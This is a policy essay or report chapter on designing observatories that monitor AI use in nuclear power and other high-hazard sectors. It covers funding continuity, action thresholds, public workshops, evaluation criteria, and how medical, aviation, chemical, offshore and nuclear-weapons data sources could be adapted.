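Many of these reports were useful, but the staff did not keep up the regular measurements. According to the European Commission's *AI Watch* page, the project ran from 2018 to 2022, and nobody has updated its dashboard data since 2020. The European Court of Auditors (2024) found that the research centre's mandate to supply methods and data covered only 2019 to 2021. The Commission therefore had no comparable figures for 2022 or 2023, when generative AI spread worldwide. It also had not set up the regularly updated indicators it had planned.

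The Joint Research Centre's *AI Watch* also revised some of its figures. It first estimated that European investment in AI grew by 39 percent in 2019, but Evas, Sipinen and colleagues (2022), in *AI Watch*, estimated 43 to 51 percent. Revisions are normal in statistics, and a good observatory would publish the old figure, the new one and the reason for the change on the same page.

AI Watch reported that the EU's priority industries for AI only partly matched those in national strategies. Neither the Commission nor its group of national experts followed this up, a failure that became public only through the outside auditors. AI Watch was monitoring the Commission's own plan on the Commission's behalf, and the Commission could ignore the results and end the monitoring.

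The European Commission (2024) replied that it had begun a new monitoring framework in 2023 and would build it with the OECD, partly to spare governments paperwork. The OECD's *Measuring AI investment* reports that in September 2025 the two organisations released a common method for measuring investment. The work continued in a new form, alongside a research hub with a broader scope, but it is too late to run a survey for 2022.

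### Paying for more than one grant

Both projects kept their websites after they stopped collecting data. Such lapses are common. Of the four other nanotechnology inventories Vance and colleagues describe, only the Danish one was still up to date by 2015. An observatory that depends on a few grants, as the genome editing observatory does, should decide in advance what it will keep doing when a grant ends.

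The observatory should protect its annual survey above its other work, because a missed year of data can't be collected later. Surveying 54 American plants would take one person about a month. Suppose the observatory costs $900,000 a year and five funders each pay a fifth. If one leaves, the remaining $720,000 can easily cover the survey, as long as the staff have already agreed to cut events and news articles first. The grants should also end in different years. A reserve of $450,000 would keep the full operation running for six months, or a minimal one for much longer.

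The founders should prepare for the host's closure too. They can deposit the questionnaires, definitions and anonymous data with two libraries in different countries, and give any qualified organisation permission to continue the series. Confidential files need a separate plan that names who will receive them and who will destroy them. Both steps cost little and are far easier to take before a crisis.

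### From a finding to an action

AI Watch's finding about mismatched priorities led to no action because nobody had to respond to it. An observatory can at least show publicly when nobody responds. For each important measure, it should agree in advance which result will trigger a letter, which official will receive it, when a reply is due, and where the reply will appear.

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot compel anyone to follow its recommendations. By law, however, the Department of Transportation must respond within 90 days to each recommendation addressed to it, and the board publishes whether it finds the response acceptable. An observatory without such a law would need the regulator to promise in writing to answer its recommendations.

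Agreeing before a survey on what result will trigger action avoids an argument afterwards. Once the survey has shown that 19 plants depend on one model, the supplier will say that 19 is not unusual, and critics will call it a scandal. Before the result is known, it is harder for either side to pick a threshold that suits it.

#### An example with one model supplier

In this invented case, the observatory and the regulator agree in January on a threshold of one-third of plants. If staff at 18 or more of the 54 plants use the same underlying language model every week for decisions that could affect safety, the observatory will write to the regulator's head of reactor safety, who will reply within 60 days.

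In the autumn, 45 plants answer the survey. Staff at 17 of them use the model, through assistants from three sellers. That is 31 percent of all 54 plants, just below the threshold. If the nine plants that didn't answer all use it too, the true figure is 26 plants, or 48 percent. When missing answers could change the result, the agreement requires the observatory's staff to telephone those plants before deciding. Five answer, and two of those use the model. The total is now 19, which is over the threshold whether or not the last four plants use the model.

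The letter gives the number of plants and the tasks but doesn't name the plants, because the observatory promised them anonymity. It adds that only six of the 19 have done the work without the model in the past year. It asks the regulator to consider two measures:

1. The supplier announces each new version and releases it to five volunteer plants two weeks before the others.
2. The other 13 plants hold a drill without the model within six months.

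The first measure would limit the damage from a bad update. Suppose each plant running a faulty version has a 20 percent chance of noticing an error in any week. If the plants notice errors independently, the chance that at least one of the five notices one within two weeks is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 percent. The supplier could then withdraw the version before it reached the other 14. With only three volunteers, the chance would fall to 74 percent.

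The regulator may refuse, for example on the grounds that the model only finds documents and engineers always read the originals before acting. This is a good answer because the observatory can test it. Staff add a question to the next survey, and if engineers at only eight of the 19 plants say they read the originals, the observatory writes to the regulator again. The observatory publishes the exchange on its website, without security details. If the regulator misses the deadline, the website should show "no reply" and the date.

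The one-third threshold is arbitrary, and no research shows that danger begins at 18 plants rather than 17. The threshold is meant to prompt someone to look into the matter, so the founders should set thresholds that produce only a few letters a year. If officials received 50 a year, they would soon send the same reply to all of them. The observatory can revise a threshold every January, but only before it has seen the results.

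### Public workshops

For the workshops that Verma and Williams plan, it would be better to invite randomly chosen households, some near nuclear plants and some far away, than to advertise, because advertisements will mostly attract people who already support or oppose nuclear power. The organisers should then select about 20 people of different ages and levels of education from those who accept, and pay them for their time.

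Another ten places could go to people who work with the tools, such as control-room operators, maintenance planners and inspectors. Suppliers and senior engineers should attend to answer questions, but the residents need time alone first, because few people will challenge a reactor engineer in front of 30 strangers.

Participants should discuss a tool they can picture. A study by the policy researcher Evan Michelson, which the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies summarised in 2013, found that the project received most attention for its work on consumer products already in shops. Participants could start with an AI assistant that helps decide which repairs can wait, see it make a mistake, and then discuss how much they would want it to do ten years from now.

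To show that a workshop changed something, the observatory can publish a draft of the next survey and its thresholds beforehand. Afterwards, it can list every suggestion and say whether staff adopted it and why. Before the workshop, staff should also give an outsider a list of the changes they already plan to make, so that the observatory can't credit residents' suggestions for a change that was already planned, such as adding a question about staff cuts.

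### What happened when Britain debated GM crops

In participatory technology assessment, members of the public examine a technology and report their conclusions to decision-makers. One of the most closely studied examples is *GM Nation?*, a debate the British government sponsored in 2003 before deciding whether to let farmers grow genetically modified crops commercially.

An independent board ran it in two parts. One part consisted of more than 600 meetings that anyone could attend, and about 37,000 people returned questionnaires. For the other, the board recruited 77 people who were not already active in the debate and divided them into ten small groups. Each group met twice, two weeks apart, and members looked into the subject on their own between meetings.

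The people who returned questionnaires were overwhelmingly hostile to GM crops. The small groups began with more mixed views and became more cautious as they learned more, though they also saw some possible benefits. A national opinion survey in the independent evaluation by Horlick-Jones and colleagues, *A Deliberative Future?* (2004), found that the wider public was also uneasy but much less firmly opposed than people at the open meetings. The evaluators thought the debate an important experiment, but criticised its tight timetable and budget and its failure to reach many people not already interested.

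The government replied publicly in March 2004. It rejected both a general ban and general approval, chose to decide case by case, and supported growing one type of GM maize under conditions. Many participants felt ignored. The company behind the maize soon gave up its plans, citing the conditions. The debate may have made the government more careful, but nobody can separate its effect from those of the field trials and scientific reviews of the same period.

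The 37,000 questionnaires were a poor guide to public opinion because the people who sent them in had chosen to take part. The 77 people in the small groups were too few to measure opinion precisely, but they could show how ordinary people's views changed when they had time to think. A nuclear observatory with little money should hold a few such groups, survey a random sample for comparison, and get the decision-maker to promise a reply before it invites anyone.

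### How to judge the observatory after three years

Michelson also asked how the public can hold such non-governmental bodies to account. One way is for an observatory to publish at the start a set of tests that outsiders can apply without the staff's help. The pass marks below are proposals, and a founder could reasonably choose others.

| Question | Evidence | Pass mark after three years |
|---|---|---|
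| Do plants take part? | Published response rate | At least 80 percent of sites in the third survey |
| Can anyone see a trend? | The three questionnaires | The same core questions every year, with no year missing |
| Are the records right? | An auditor checks 50 at random against plant documents | No more than five with a serious error |
| Does it find anything new? | Share of recorded uses that were not already public | At least one-third |
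| Do recipients answer? | Public record of letters and replies | At least three-quarters answered on time |
| Does anyone act? | Changes that a recipient confirms in writing | At least two |
| Is it independent? | List of funders and amounts | None pays more than a quarter |
| Will it last? | Signed agreements | Money for the annual survey for two more years |

Even if the auditor finds no serious errors in 50 records, the true error rate could be as high as about 6 percent. The audit would still have revealed the problem with the nanotechnology inventory, where most entries lacked adequate support.

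The number of actions taken on the observatory's findings is the most important measure and the easiest to inflate. A regulator might thank the observatory out of politeness for a change it had already planned. An outsider should ask for a document written before the observatory's letter, such as a work plan, and check whether it already included the change.

Citations are a poor test of whether an observatory is working. Vance and colleagues counted more than 2,580 articles that cited the nanotechnology project's website, and 88 percent of the experts they surveyed had used the project's inventory in their work. Yet most of the inventory's claims were unverified at the time, and people cited it partly because there was nothing better. Accident figures don't help either, because three years without a serious accident is normal with or without an observatory.

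If too few people answer the observatory's survey and its findings lead to too little action, more time is unlikely to help. Its funders should then pay to have the data put in order and offer the survey to an organisation that plants and regulators are more willing to answer.

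## Adapting the observatory to aviation, chemicals, offshore oil, medicine and nuclear forces

The nuclear design relies on conditions that other industries may lack. Regulators know where every reactor is, plants already report many of their faults, and one person could survey all 54 American sites in about a month. Verma and Williams suggest in passing that an observatory could cover high-hazard sectors in general, including aviation, oil and gas, medicine and defence. Anyone extending the design to those sectors has to work out which parts would still function there.

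### Four questions about a sector

1. How many operators are there?
2. Does a regulator license each site or each product?
3. Do people already report events?
4. Who supplies the AI?

The number of operators determines whether staff can survey all of them. In a country with 5,000 hospitals, a survey that took three hours per hospital would take 15,000 hours, or about nine years of one person's work. A random sample of 400 would take 1,200 hours and, if all of them replied, would give the percentage of hospitals using a tool, accurate to within about five percentage points. But if the tool turned out to be faulty, staff would not know which hospitals outside the sample to warn.

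The observatory can start from licensing records. Where regulators license sites, as in nuclear power, the records list possible users of AI, and the observatory has to find out which tools they use. Product licences, as in medicine, list the tools but leave the observatory to identify the users. Where event reporting exists, adding a question about AI to the current form costs much less than building a new system. If a few suppliers serve most of a sector, they can describe their models once for all their customers.

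The answers below are rough, especially the numbers of operators.

| Sector | Operators | Licensing | Event reporting | AI suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | A few hundred plants | Each plant | National and international | Specialist firms, often using general models |
| Aviation | Hundreds of airlines, plus airports, repair firms and air traffic services | Aircraft types and operators | Extensive, including near misses | Aircraft makers and software firms |
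| Chemicals | Thousands of major-hazard sites in the EU alone | The most dangerous sites must submit safety reports | Major accidents; few near misses | Makers of control systems, general software firms |
| Offshore oil and gas | A few dozen companies in a country such as Norway, plus contractors | Fields and installations | Extensive, but with no AI criteria in Norway in 2025 | Specialists, and firms from other industries |
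| Medicine | Thousands of hospitals in a large country | Devices, but not much other software | Compulsory for device makers | Hundreds of device makers, general software firms |
| Nuclear forces | Nine states | No outside licence | Secret | Military contractors, state laboratories, some commercial AI firms |

### Medicine has a list of products but not of users

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of AI-enabled medical devices that companies may sell in the United States. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* counted 1,614 devices in September 2026, up from 1,451 the year before. About 76 percent are for radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026).

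FDA officials compile the agency's list of AI-enabled devices mainly by searching the public summaries of authorised devices for AI-related terms. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* warns that the list is therefore not comprehensive. A product that its maker calls "automated image analysis" could drop out of the list, as gene editing trials dropped out of the WHO's registry.

The law creates a larger gap in the FDA's list. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA has no authority over software for hospital administration or patient records, or over some software that advises doctors, provided they can review the basis for the advice themselves. By September 2026 the FDA had authorised no devices that use generative AI. A hospital could use a language model to draft every discharge letter and summarise every patient's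 history, and the list would still suggest that medicine did not use generative AI. The FDA plans to look for ways to tag devices built on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies adapt for many products. Tags would help identify those devices, but the list would still omit the hospital's drafting and summarising tools.

An entry also shows only that a company is allowed to sell a device, the first of the five steps of adoption. It does not show which hospitals bought the device or which version they run. Since 2022, American law has let manufacturers make certain changes without a new application if they agreed them with the FDA in advance, so two hospitals could be using noticeably different software under the same entry.

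Authorisation also does not mean that anyone has shown a benefit to patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and journals for every device cleared by 5 December 2025. He could link only 34 to a registered prospective trial, and only three to a study of outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital. The search would have missed studies that did not name the device, but probably too few to change the overall finding.

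#### What the failure reports leave out

American medical device makers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined 943 such reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023. None gave the location of the event, and about a third had no date. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose meter, accounted for 594 of the reports, though their makers may just be more diligent about reporting than others. Two reports were classed as deaths, but neither description indicated that the device was responsible.

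The form's three categories are malfunction, injury and death. None suits data drift, in which an AI system becomes less accurate because, for example, a hospital's patients now differ from those in the system's training data. The system is still working as its makers built it, and the decline has no clear date. A nuclear observatory that copied this form would have the same trouble recording data drift.

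In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices, of which companies had recalled 43. The most common problems reported for the recalled devices concerned how people used them, ahead of software faults and wrong output. Companies had recalled 2.6 percent of the devices with a published clinical performance study and 7.8 percent of those without one.

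The investigators searched the FDA's database of failure reports and safety notices from 18 European countries, and 22 of the 43 recalled devices appeared in neither. An earlier study, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, similarly found no reported adverse event for 26 of 40 recalled devices. Some manufacturers may have found the fault before it hurt anyone, but an observatory that relied on failure reports alone would still have missed about half of the recalled devices.

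However, recalls are a poor measure of AI failure. Software problems caused three-quarters of the 113 recalls in the earlier study, but others concerned a weak battery or a faulty lock on a scanner. Ren and colleagues found a recall rate of 12.1 percent for devices that combine software with hardware and 2.1 percent for software alone. Many of the recalls may therefore have had nothing to do with AI.

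Nobody can calculate a rate of harm from these numbers, because nobody knows how often hospitals use each device. A review of the evidence, *From model failure to system harm*, found no estimate of AI-related harm with a proper denominator. It also cites an analysis of 266 reports in which only 4 percent described near misses. A medical observatory should therefore use the FDA's list as its register of products and spend its own money on what is missing, which is a sample survey of the tools hospitals use, including unlisted ones, and a confidential channel for reporting near misses.

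### Aviation has good reporting but no count

Aviation already has that kind of channel in NASA's confidential reporting system. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also has a detailed vocabulary for AI. Its roadmap of May 2023 sets out four levels, which EASA (2026) summarised for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that September.

They look deceptively like the five levels of the American nuclear regulator. The table matches each kind of use with its nearest equivalent.

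| What the AI does | EASA | American nuclear regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Gathers or analyses information with no link to a decision | Level 0 | Level 1 |
| Helps a person to decide | Level 1 | Level 1, or Level 2 if safety, security or control could be affected |
| Decides or acts under human oversight | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| Operates with little or no human intervention | Level 3 | Level 4 |

Merging the two industries' records and sorting them by level would put nuclear tools that recommend a repair, for a person to accept or reject, in Level 2 alongside aviation systems that carry out their own decisions. A reader would wrongly conclude that the two industries had given AI the same degree of control.

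EASA's proposal on checking is more useful than its numbers. It says that a tool may not need formal qualification, meaning proof that people can depend on it, if its users fully and independently verify its output. If they rely on unverified output in safety-related work, the tool should need qualification in proportion to the risk. A tool used in such work could therefore be approved without qualification and later need it, even though its software hadn't changed, because engineers who verified every result in the first year were verifying only one in ten by the third. An observatory would detect this change if it asked every year how much of the output engineers verify.

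The categories may still change. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. In June 2026 it published draft guidance that extends to Level 3, including operations where the responsible person is somewhere else or not present at all (EASA, 2026). The public could comment until August.

None of this shows how much aviation uses AI. EASA advises national authorities to start by finding out where AI is already used or proposed in safety-related work, including in their own offices, which is also an observatory's first task. EASA has surveyed aviation professionals, but the survey covered their attitudes to eight hypothetical uses. They gave an average acceptance score of 4.4 out of 7, and two-thirds rejected at least one use, according to Digital Watch's *EASA survey reveals cautious optimism over aviation AI ethics*.

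An aviation observatory would need to collect the missing data in two ways. Aircraft makers could describe the AI built into each type of aircraft, since every airline flying that type would have it. Airlines and repair firms would each have to report the AI tools they use for planning, maintenance and office work, since these vary between companies.

### Chemicals: a regulator's database and a record of accidents

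Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, has built something close to a small observatory. Chambers, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors*, collected 247 uses of AI in 14 sectors, including chemicals. An anonymous online survey in late 2024 supplied 150 of them, and HSE staff supplied the rest. Inspectors can search the resulting database to learn whether anyone has seen a particular application before, and staff keep adding to it.

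A quarter of the examples involved generating health and safety documents, such as risk assessments, and chemical companies contributed a significant share of these. Some respondents also used AI to help with hazard and operability studies, in which a team works through a plant asking what would happen if, for example, a flow stopped or reversed. The worry about AI-written licensing documents therefore applies to chemical plants too, since an engineer who accepts a generated list of hazards may never think of one it omits.

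Another 21 percent of the examples concerned control of plant or equipment, and only 3.6 percent concerned maintenance. These percentages can't be read as shares of industry, because the team recruited mostly through LinkedIn and the question about AI applications included only health and safety examples, such as hazard detection and safety training. People who use AI to schedule pump repairs may not have thought to mention it.

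A third of the project's examples ended up in the category "Other". When the team checked its automatic classifier, most of the errors came from descriptions that mixed several uses, which is a good reason to keep to one use per record. For computer vision, 23.5 percent of the answers about the type of technology were "don't know". People who buy a camera system often can't say what technology it uses, so the observatory should ask the supplier.

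HSE also points out that British law requires a risk assessment for any use of AI that affects health and safety at work. A chemical observatory could ask a random sample of sites for those assessments to learn what the companies thought could go wrong. If a site could not produce one, perhaps nobody there had considered the risks.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre runs eMARS, the European Union's database of accidents involving dangerous substances. Governments must report an accident if, for example, it kills someone or does at least €2 million of damage on the site, and they have up to a year to do so. They can also submit near misses that hold a technical lesson. The public reports don't name the company, which makes them easier to share but harder to match with a list of companies that use AI.

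The eMARS reporting threshold is too high for most AI failures. If an assistant recommends the wrong valve setting and an operator notices, the case reaches eMARS only if a government considers it instructive. After a serious explosion, investigators would mention AI in their report only if they had thought to ask about it. Even if the form included a question about AI, answers would accumulate slowly. Britain has also left the EU and no longer has to contribute, so HSE's data on AI uses and the EU's data on accidents cover different countries, and an observatory could not divide one by the other to get a rate.

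### Offshore oil and gas: evidence from audits

Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, named AI as its main risk issue for 2025. In Havtil's *Weak risk management of AI in high-hazard industry*, principal engineer Elisabeth Lootz said that nobody had developed criteria for reporting AI-related incidents. Companies had reported none to Havtil, and nobody had investigated one. The lack of reports is almost meaningless, because without criteria a company that had such an incident would not have known to report it.

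Havtil knows a lot from other sources. Lootz, Bergh and Heide (2025) drew on audits, meetings and commissioned studies since 2018 and found that most offshore AI advises operators or engineers, for instance by spotting corrosion in images or planning maintenance. Some drilling systems have begun to take more direct control under supervision, and a few robots inspect underwater equipment on their own.

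The auditors also saw how companies make decisions, which a questionnaire would rarely reveal. Many managers and developers told them that a system would be safe because a person would always be there to step in, but seemed not to know the research on how badly people do this. Workers' safety delegates were often absent from digital projects. When future users took part, they sometimes joined late or considered only normal operations, not emergencies. The auditors met well-informed developers too.

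Lootz and colleagues do not say how many projects they examined, and "frequently" could mean 40 percent of them or 90 percent. Regulators also tend to visit companies they are worried about, so these projects may not be typical. An observatory could improve this evidence with little extra work by asking auditors to answer the same few questions in every audit, such as "Did a safety delegate take part before the company chose the system?" After 20 audits, it could calculate how often the answer was yes and compare that with the next 20, as long as the regulator recorded why it had picked each company.

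Norway's most useful resource for an observatory is an annual study of offshore risk that began in 1999. It tracks events that can precede a major accident, such as gas leaks and loss of control over a well, and includes surveys and interviews. Because it started long before the current AI tools, it provides a baseline that most industries lack. Havtil could ask whether an AI system contributed to each event and add questions about AI use to the survey. The indicators had already been improving for many years, however, so a further fall in leaks after companies adopt AI would not show that AI caused it.

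### Nuclear forces and the limits of open sources

No military will tell an observatory which AI tools help to run its nuclear weapons, so surveys, staff interviews, near-miss reports and site audits all fail. The confidential review board fails too, because no government would clear outsiders to read the files. The observatory must therefore rely on published material. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), shows how much can be learned from it.

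An observatory is quite good for tracking what governments say. In 2024 China and the United States both affirmed the importance of human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In a 2025 white paper on arms control, China returned to an older, broader phrase, human control over "relevant weapon systems". Comparing the two texts shows that the explicit mention of nuclear weapons has gone, but not whether the policy changed. Saalman treats the wording as a sign of ambiguity.

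Open sources also link AI to particular equipment. Official statements are often vague, but technical journals, company announcements and the press describe individual functions, such as guiding a missile, sorting satellite images or planning aircraft maintenance. Saalman found that this material varied less across the three countries than their official policies did, and suggested it as a starting point for talks on reducing risk.

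The study cannot establish whether AI has a part in a decision to launch. Much of what outsiders know about Chinese nuclear command comes from secondary sources, and the study often reports only that a country "may" have integrated AI or is "thought" to have done so. The equipment is also ambiguous, because many of the listed aircraft and missiles can carry either conventional or nuclear weapons, and some drones would only accompany a nuclear bomber. The presence of AI in a bomber's sensor pod is little evidence of who decides to drop the bomb. Saalman judges that India's advances in military AI are not strongly connected with nuclear weapons, though they could be in future.

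A simple count of documented uses would also mislead, because it would measure openness. The United States publishes by far the most about AI and nuclear weapons, with China a distant second, so the United States would rank first even if another country secretly used more AI. Governments and arms companies may exaggerate as well, to frighten an enemy or attract a buyer.

An observatory of nuclear forces should therefore record claims, each with its source, its date and a grade for the strength of the evidence. When it finds no evidence that AI is used, it should record "no evidence found", never "not used". It should also save a copy of every document. Saalman reports that references to nuclear disarmament are disappearing from the online material of an AI partnership that India has led, and a researcher with only a link could not later prove that they had existed.

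### One observatory or several

The best reason for a single observatory is that different industries may depend on the same software. Havtil's *AI and risk in Norway's petroleum industry* found that offshore companies want complete products even when the suppliers designed them for other industries. EASA notes that suppliers and data flows often cross borders. The same language model may draft risk assessments for a chemical works and, under another brand, summarise fault reports at a nuclear plant.

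Suppose an update causes that model to occasionally drop the word "not" from an instruction. In one month, staff report two cases from nuclear plants, three from chemical works, two from oil platforms and three from hospitals. Analysts in each sector might attribute their two or three faulty summaries to chance, but someone who saw all ten reports, with the same model and version listed on each, would contact the supplier the same day.

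We do not know how often this would happen. The FDA's list gives manufacturers but not the models their products use, and the British and Norwegian studies publish no supplier totals. The case for sharing rests on a plausible mechanism and a few observations rather than a measured overlap.

The case against a single body is more practical. Sectors can use the same term differently, as the two versions of Level 2 show. An "event" may require a death in eMARS, but in aviation it can be a misread clearance. Rules also differ. A hospital can adopt some advisory software without FDA approval, whereas a nuclear regulator may want to see anything that affects a plant's safety equipment. Verma and Williams find some common ground in the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, which the nuclear, aviation and car industries all use. But they describe work on safety cases for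 AI as very limited, and the examples they cite concern hypothetical systems.

Trust is the hardest thing for different sectors to share. Pilots report their mistakes to NASA because they have seen its reporting system protect them for fifty years. Nurses and drilling engineers have no such experience, and one leak from a joint observatory could stop people in every sector from reporting. Few plant managers would confide in an organisation that also investigates nuclear weapons, so the work on nuclear forces should be separate even if the other sectors share an observatory.

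The sensible compromise is to give each sector its own observatory, with staff who know the industry and can promise confidentiality. A small shared office would hold only the information needed to recognise a common fault, and would receive no names of people or sites. When it found a match, it would alert the sector observatories, which would warn their members.

### The minimum common fields

The shared office needs far less than the full nuclear use record. Nine fields would probably be enough.

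| Field | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Sector and country | Where the use takes place, without naming the site |
| Task and decision | What the tool produces and what somebody decides with it |
| Product and model | Fixed identifiers for the application, the underlying model and the host |
| Version | The version in use and the date of the last change |
| Status | Announced, under test, in routine use or withdrawn |
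| Approval | Approved for this task, approved for another task, or not approved |
| Who decides | AI informs, AI recommends, AI acts under supervision, or AI acts alone |
| Who checks | Whether a person verifies the output before anyone acts, and against what |
| Evidence | Source, date and confidence |

The approval field comes from medicine. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026), a framework for reviewing clinical AI failures, records the approved use and the actual use separately, and includes a category for consumer tools that nobody approved. The distinction matters in any industry where engineers can use chatbots on their phones. The plain descriptions under "Who decides" replace the numbered levels, though each sector can keep its own scale in its own files.

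An event report would contain the identifier of the use record, a sentence on what the AI got wrong, and a yes or no for whether actual harm occurred. It would omit severity because there is no common scale for a wrong answer that delays a flight and one that delays a cancer diagnosis. The shared office doesn't need such a scale to see that the same model produced both.

The nuclear and offshore observatories could test the idea before anyone pays for a permanent office. Each might identify the models underlying 100 tools, and the two could then compare lists. If 30 of the nuclear tools ran on models also used offshore, a shared alert system would be well worth its cost, but if only one did, the two staffs could call each other when a problem arose.
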